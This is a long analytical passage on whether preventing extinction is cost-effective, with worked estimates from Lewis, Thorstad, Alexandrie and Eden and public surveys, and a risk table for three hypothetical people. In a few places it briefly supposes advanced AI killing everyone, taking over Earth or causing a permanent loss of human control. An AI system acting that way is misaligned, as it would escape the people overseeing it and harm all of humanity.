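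### The cost of a year of life

A charitable donor faces a different question from a government, because the donor can save lives anywhere. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis made a first rough estimate for donors of what preventing extinction is worth on a person-affecting view.

The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. Lewis assumed that each person would lose the difference, 32.5 years, if everyone died, for a total of 247 billion years. This is a little low, since people who have already reached 38 can expect to live past 70.5. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, or 0.01% per year. Following Millett and Snyder-Beattie, he also assumed that spending $1 billion in a year would remove a hundredth of that year's risk.

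The plain multiplication is then

247 billion × 0.01% × 1% = 247,000 years of life

for $1 billion, or about $4,050 per year of life. Lewis reports a mean of $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. His model is no more pessimistic about the benefit, since it saves about 330,000 years of life on average, which would be only $3,000 each.

The $9,200 figure is probably higher because Lewis used ranges instead of single numbers and then averaged the cost per year of life. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to save 100,000 years of life or 400,000. It saves 250,000 on average, so each expected year costs $4,000. But the cost per year is $10,000 in the first case and $2,500 in the second, which average to $6,250. Cases in which the money achieves little have a very high cost per year, which raises the average. The cost per expected year is the better figure for deciding where to give, so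 $3,000 to $4,000 represents Lewis's assumptions more fairly than $9,200.

This is still expensive compared with the best global health charities. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) estimates that its top charities save a life for about $3,500 to $5,500, by providing things like malaria nets, vitamin A and encouragement to vaccinate infants. They mostly save young children. If each child lives another 60 years, a year of life costs about $60 to $90. On the plain multiplication, saving a year of life by preventing extinction costs roughly 45 to 70 times as much.

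Saving the next life may cost more than GiveWell's average, because donors fund the cheapest opportunities first. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an allocation more than twice the $427 million that GiveWell directed from all its donors in 2025. But the cost of saving a child would have to rise enormously to close the gap.

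Different assumptions about the risk could close the gap more easily. If the risk of extinction were 10% per century instead of 1%, the cost would fall to just under $400 per year of life. A commenter on *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* pointed out that the same work would also prevent smaller catastrophes, and guessed that this might make it ten times as valuable. Either change alone would leave the work several times more expensive than the health charities, but both together could make it cheaper, at about $40 per year of life.

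Another commenter suggested assuming a 1 in 10 risk that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. That comes to $125 per life saved, compared with about $130,000 on Lewis's assumptions. Nearly all of this thousandfold difference arises because Lewis's $1 billion removes a hundredth of one year's risk of 0.01%, while the commenter's removes a hundredth of a 10% risk spread over 50 years. A third commenter had worked on a model that gave £2 per year of healthy life, but admitted that the model's figure for the effect of research was "just pulled from the air".

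Lewis thought preventing extinction was unlikely to be the best way to help people alive today, and that it would be suspicious if it were. He still concluded that it was good value compared with much of what rich countries spend on healthcare. Shulman and Thornley's programme similarly passes the government's test easily, at about $2.2 million per American life. Counting everyone in the world, it costs about $80,000 per life, or $16,000 if it cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points. Both figures are higher than the cost per life saved at the best health charities.

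### The table for A, B and C

A's family has 235 years left, but would lose them all only if everyone died tomorrow. If extinction came in 2090, A, A's partner and A's mother would already be dead. Suppose the catastrophe is equally likely to come at any time in the 74 years to 2100. Somebody with n years left (and n below 74) then loses an average of

n² / (2 × 74)

years if everyone dies. That is about 11 years each for A and A's partner, 33 for each child and 1.5 for A's mother. The total is about 89 years, not 235. Lewis makes a similar point when he says that on this kind of view, near risks matter more than distant ones.

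A also loses years in catastrophes that humanity survives. The tournament counted any event that killed more than 10% of people, so how many would die is a guess. Suppose it is a quarter. A's expected loss from each threat is then

(chance of extinction × 89) + (chance of a smaller catastrophe × 25% × 89)

where the chance of a smaller catastrophe is the tournament's figure for catastrophe minus its figure for extinction. The low figures in the table use the superforecasters' medians and the high ones the domain experts'.

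| | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 4% to 8% | 0.8% to 3% | 2.13% to 12% |
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.074% to 0.55% | 0.01% to 1% | 0.38% to 3% |
| A: years of the family's life | 0.9 to 2.2 | 0.2 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 4.7 |
| B: share of humanity's future learning | 0.074% to 0.55%, plus collapse without recovery | 0.01% to 1%, plus collapse without recovery | 0.38% to 3%, less if AI systems carry on the learning |
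| B: legacy | At risk even if humanity recovers | Safer, since libraries would survive | Probably lost if AI kills everyone |
| C: share of future freedom | 0.074% to 0.55%, more if a dictatorship follows | 0.01% to 1%, more if surveillance becomes permanent | 0.38% to 3%, plus coups and lasting loss of control |
| C: virtue | No loss unless C helps to cause it | No loss unless C helps to cause it | No loss unless C helps to cause it |

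If terrorists account for a fifth of the risk from engineered pandemics, bioterrorism costs A's family between two weeks and three months.

For A, nuclear war ranks slightly above AI on the superforecasters' figures, but this depends on the guess about how many people smaller catastrophes would kill. If they killed only 10% of people, AI would rank first, as it already does on the experts' figures.

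AI is the worst of the three for B on both sets, unless B would accept AI systems as heirs. It is also the worst for C, and worse than the table shows. The AI researchers' median of 10% is for extinction or permanent disempowerment, which is closer to what C fears than the event behind the tournament's 3%. But because the events differ and the 10% has no fixed end date, it doesn't belong in the same cell.

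The AI column shows only losses, but AI might also lengthen A's life, and A might accept some risk for that. In slides by Jones (2025), the highest risk that a very cautious person should accept is 2% or less, but it rises to about 25% if AI halves the death rate. A therefore can't use the 0.7 to 4.7 years alone to decide whether people should build advanced AI. Those figures are more useful for deciding how much to spend on making it safer if people are going to build it anyway.

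The table describes B's legacy and C's virtue in words because a number would add nothing. B could invent a score for how much it matters that somebody finishes B's work, but any calculation based on that score would be no more reliable than the score itself. The numbers for different people also can't be added up or used to show who loses more, because A's 0.9 years and B's 0.074% of humanity's learning have no common unit.

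### Common mistakes

Multiplying the superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by the family's 235 years would overstate the family's expected loss. The result, 9.4 years, is ten times the figure in the table. The 235 years are what the family would lose if everyone died now, but most people would probably survive the catastrophe that the 4% refers to, and it could happen at any time up to 2100.

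Risks over different periods are easy to confuse when the percentages are the same. Lewis and Jones both start from a 1% risk of extinction, but Lewis's is for a century and Jones's main figure is for a decade. Someone who combined Lewis's risk with Jones's cost of reducing it, or the reverse, could be wrong by a factor of ten.

Double counting can happen within a threat or between threats. The experts' 12% for an AI catastrophe already includes their 3% for extinction, so adding the two to get 15% counts extinction twice. If an AI system started a nuclear war, some forecasters might count the war under both threats. The sum of the three columns is therefore best treated as an upper estimate.

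It is also a mistake to assume that an event is likely because it would cause a large loss. Extinction would kill all five members of A's family, but at the superforecasters' 0.01% chance of extinction from engineered pathogens, they lose only about three days in expectation. Rounding such a small probability down to zero is a mistake too. For eight billion people, a 0.01% chance that everyone dies means 800,000 expected deaths.

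## When concern becomes a top priority

Someone who cares only about people alive today has good reason to support precautions against catastrophe, but rarely to put them ahead of everything else. On Gregory Lewis's assumptions, preventing extinction costs about $4,050 per year of life saved, while the best health charities save a year of life for $60 to $90. Unless these assumptions are far too pessimistic, most of the case for putting extinction prevention first has to rest on concern for people who don't exist yet.

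### The size of the future

Nick Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that there could be enough future people to make reducing existential risk a top priority. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023), Alexandrie and Eden cite an estimate of 10²⁴ expected future lives. On the total view, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion billion would then be worth as much as saving a million lives.

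Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who accept this view should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" (quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*). He has also defended a rule of thumb, which he calls Maxipok, that anyone impartially pursuing the good of everyone should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

But the number of future lives depends on risks in later centuries as well as in this one. Surviving this century is worth much less if something is likely to kill everyone in the next.

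### If the risk never falls

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows how much difference this makes, using a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is

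v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. The survivors get this century, worth v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together come to v/r. The gain is therefore

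f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving the risk produces the same gain whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only one point, but survival is then worth 50 centuries, so the gain is also half a century.

Even removing this century's risk completely is worth no more than v. With eight billion people, v is 800 billion years of life. Removing a trillionth of the risk is worth about ten months of one person's life, and Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

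This could still be enough to put extinction prevention first, though it is far from astronomical. Lewis assumed that $1 billion would remove 1% of one year's risk, or 0.01% of a century's. In the simple model, that reduction is worth 80 million years of life, at a cost of $12.50 each. Someone who gives future people equal weight would find extinction prevention five to seven times cheaper than the health charities, at least if the charities benefit only the children they save. An advantage that small could easily disappear if Lewis was too optimistic about what the money achieves.

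Later centuries might also be better than this one, because more people could be alive or their lives could be happier. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, calculates how much removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth in that case.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
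| In proportion to time | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| With the square of time | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| With the cube of time | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

The last row might apply if humanity spread through space in every direction at a steady speed. Thorstad doubts this, partly because the best forecasts show the human population shrinking. But even with growth this fast, the benefit is enormous only if the risk is low. So people who argue that preventing extinction matters more than anything else because the risk is high may be weakening their own argument.

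### The time of perils

A high risk strengthens the argument if the risk is temporary. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this for a weekend and the other for a year, and either can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should do almost anything to improve their odds. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they should try to enjoy the days they have.

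Carl Sagan thought humanity was more like the first person. He called the present a "time of perils", in which technology has given people the means to destroy themselves before they have learned to control it. If the danger lasts N centuries and S is the value of the safe future that follows, then cutting this century's risk by f is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S

The first part is less than fv, so any very large value must come from the second. In that part, f × r is the increase in the chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries. The table shows what removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth.

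| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

So the danger has to end soon, and the risk afterwards has to be very low. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect this and finds none convincing.

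One reason the risk might fall sharply is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes it will grow in civilisational virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk so much. A united world would have more reason to protect everyone, but China and India each already have over 15% of the world's people, so a world government would look after fewer than seven times as many people as either does now. Voters may also reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

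Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic reason to expect existential risk to fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, the risk may rise at first but eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils. But the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the risks from AI and engineered pathogens come mainly from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. Societies in the model also spend the right amount on safety, although in practice each country would rather leave the cost to others.

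Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 from all causes. An AI that had taken over Earth could probably overcome a colony on Mars. Settlements many light years away would be safer, but reaching them would take millennia.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This omission matters because many of the people who fear AI most also expect it to make humanity much safer if it goes well. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since it could copy itself exactly and check the copies against stored originals. This might keep humanity safe for a very long time, but it might also make a tyranny permanent, which for C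 would be about as bad as extinction.

The time of perils hypothesis can matter even to people who doubt it. If there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, that possibility alone makes removing a tenth of this century's risk worth 16v, compared with 0.1v in the simple model. The possibility would add less than 0.1v only if its chance were below about 1 in 1,600. Thorstad's objections are good reasons to doubt the hypothesis, but they don't seem strong enough to make it that unlikely.

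### Other ways to affect later generations

The comparison with health charities counted only the years lived by the children those charities save. Alexandrie and Eden argue that saving lives now could also raise the population permanently.

They assume that governments care mainly about people alive today and fund the best precautions first, until an extra dollar does equally well against every danger. Someone who cares about all generations can then compare dangers using the ratio

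share of all present and future lives lost / share of present lives lost

This ratio is 1 for extinction. If half of humanity died and the population soon recovered, it would be close to zero. But if the population stayed at half of what it would have been, the ratio would be 1, and preventing such a disaster would be as good a use of money as preventing extinction. Whether the population recovers depends on how people decide how many children to have:

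- **Social norms.** If people want the same number of children whatever they earn, the population never catches up, so the ratio is 1 for a disaster of any size.
- **Limited resources.** If land and other resources limit the population, survivors have more each and raise larger families until the population recovers. The ratio is then below 1. But protecting farmland from permanent destruction would raise the population permanently.
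- **Wages and wealth.** After a disaster, survivors can afford more children, but higher wages also make it more costly to take time off to raise them. In Alexandrie and Eden's version of a standard economic model, disasters that kill more than about 13% of people lead to an even larger permanent fall in population.

The paper warns against relying on its exact figures. Its result for disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion is more robust. If a nuclear war killed half of humanity and destroyed half of all factories, homes and machines, wages would stay about the same. Survivors would then have as many children as before, and the population would remain half as large as it would have been without the war.

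The same reasoning applies to saving lives. Alexandrie and Eden imagine spending $5,000 to save a life with bed nets and another $40,000 to give that person an average share of the world's capital. With 10²⁴ expected future lives, each $100 spent this way would add 275 billion lives in the long run, over 1,000 times a published estimate for biosecurity spending.

They don't want this number taken literally, because it assumes that people will keep choosing their family size in the same way indefinitely. Putting their $45,000 into Thorstad's simple model gives a less extreme comparison. One more person would then be alive at any time for as long as humanity lasts. If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, that comes to 9,900 expected years of life at about $4.50 each, which is cheaper than the $12.50 for extinction prevention. If the risk is 20%, it comes to only 400 years at over $110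 each. The two options break even at a risk of about 2.7% per century.

Bostrom's argument assumes that the effects of saving one child are temporary. This is a very large assumption, about as large as the opposite one, that one extra person today means one extra person in ten thousand years.

People can also affect how good the future is, and not just how many people live in it. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, accepts that the long-term future matters most but rejects Maxipok. It divides the benefit of an action into two parts:

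(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if people avoid it. The label 0 means doing nothing, and 1 means taking the action. For the strong world government described earlier, the first part is a gain of 1 unit from preventing extinction, and the second is a loss of 5 units from making the future worse. Under maxipok, only the first part counts.

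Ignoring the second part would make sense if nearly every future were either almost worthless or almost as good as possible. Bostrom has suggested that many fairly good civilisations would eventually move towards the best one. But a dictator might learn what is right and not care, or avoid finding out. Different groups might also divide up space, and some might use their shares much better than others. The future could then have almost any value between nothing and the best possible.

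According to the paper, a lock-in this century, after which some institutions or values almost never change, is at least as likely as extinction. It therefore recommends also working on decisions such as who controls advanced AI, what rights digital beings have and how people divide up space. This is a persuasive argument against having a single priority. Whether such work is better than preventing extinction depends on whether people can predict which institutions will still seem good in thousands of years, which may be harder than predicting that extinction would be bad.

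### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Bostrom's argument can justify acting on almost any chance of preventing extinction, however small. Suppose a stranger offers to save 10²⁴ lives by magic if you hand over your wallet. Even if you give this a one in 10²⁰ chance of being true, the expected benefit is 10,000 lives. Most people would keep their wallet, and they may reasonably distrust any argument for preventing extinction that seems to work in the same way.

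One reply is that extinction isn't that unlikely, since the superforecasters' median estimate was a 1% chance by 2100. But a donor also needs to know how likely their own money is to prevent it. On Lewis's assumptions, a $10,000 donation lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 billion.

The philosopher Bradley Monton suggests treating very small probabilities as zero. But if 100,000 people who could each give $10,000 did this, they would all decide that donating was pointless. Their combined $1 billion would have lowered the risk by one in a million, saving an expected 8,000 lives among people alive today.

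The donation therefore differs from the stranger's promise, because it helps slightly to reduce a danger that many informed people take seriously. The promise is almost certainly false, and 100,000 similar promises would probably all be false too. The figure of 10²⁴ lives falls between the two in credibility, because it depends on guesses about humanity spreading through space. Someone can reasonably give small reductions in risk their full weight without basing decisions on the most speculative futures.

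Another reply is that there may be a limit to how good the future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world of a hundred billion happy, free people at peace with one another. Hardly anyone would trade that world for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. If value has a limit, a small enough chance of even the best outcome is never worth a large sacrifice.

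But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit. A hellish world with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Someone who accepts a limit on the value of happiness but not on the badness of suffering could conclude that even a tiny chance of an enormous hell makes humanity's survival bad in expectation.

### When every value points the same way

Gavin Leech's claim that extinction threatens nearly every value can also look too convenient. It would be surprising if the best way to support art were also the best way to advance science, protect freedom and save children. Someone who already favours a cause and finds that every value supports it may have looked harder for arguments in its favour than against it.

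Extinction would be bad on many different values because they all depend on people being alive, so this overlap isn't suspicious. But it doesn't follow that everyone who holds these values should make preventing extinction their top priority. That depends on how likely extinction is, how good they would be at preventing it and what they would otherwise do, all of which vary from person to person.

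A useful check is to compare preventing extinction with the best alternative under each value. For an art lover, that would be the best arts funding they can find, not malaria nets. If preventing extinction were still a top priority under several very different values, the agreement between them would be much more convincing.

### What the public puts first

Coleman and colleagues asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, and 63% agreed. But when another sample ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

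People disagreed strongly about how to rank extinction, which the average doesn't show. Its ranks varied more than those for any other issue, and more than they would have if people had ranked it at random, so many people must have put it near the top or bottom.

The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and 92% thought humanity could do something to reduce it, so the ranking isn't explained by people thinking extinction is impossible or beyond anyone's control. But the median American thought the chance would have to be 30% for prevention to be the top priority. In China, the median estimate was 15% and the median threshold 40%.

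Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower the threshold. They first asked some people how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This roughly halved the median threshold for extinction, from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't significantly change how people ranked extinction against other issues. Training people for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply probabilities by stakes didn't significantly change the rankings either. People therefore don't seem to base their priorities on the probabilities they report.

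The wording of the question also matters. In the experiment with the city, people compared extinction with five other issues, and both groups leaned slightly towards extinction. Schubert and colleagues found that Americans on average considered it more important to fund work on extinction than other areas of government, such as education and health care. The evidence therefore shows that many people care about extinction but have no settled view of how it compares with more familiar problems, not that they consistently rank it sixth.

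### What A, B and C would put first

A would put the family's own health and safety first, because A can do much more about those than about nuclear war. But A should still vote for cheap precautions. If the family is American, Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost its five members about $6,000 over ten years. If it works as well as Shulman and Thornley assume, it would give the family about six more weeks of expected life in total. Neither the size of the future nor the time of perils makes any difference to A.

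B's hopes for learning give B a reason to put preventing extinction first, especially extinction caused by AI. This could be true even if the risk never falls. In the simple model, Lewis's $1 billion is worth nearly four days of humanity's learning. Spent on research, with average results, the same money would produce that much learning only if the world spent $100 billion a year or less on research, and it spends far more. If Lewis overestimated the effect of the money a hundredfold, B should fund research instead. B's legacy is a reason to keep some time for B's own work, which nobody else is likely to do.

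If humanity can complete science, B also has less reason than C to worry about which kind of society survives, as long as that society keeps learning. C's top priority would be preventing any permanent loss of freedom, whether through extinction, dictatorship or loss of control to AI. The best work for C would reduce several of these risks at once. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests preventing any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern advanced AI, and writing major treaties so that they lapse unless governments renew them. For C, a surveillance scheme would be much less dangerous if it also lapsed unless renewed. C would also have to campaign honestly for either measure.
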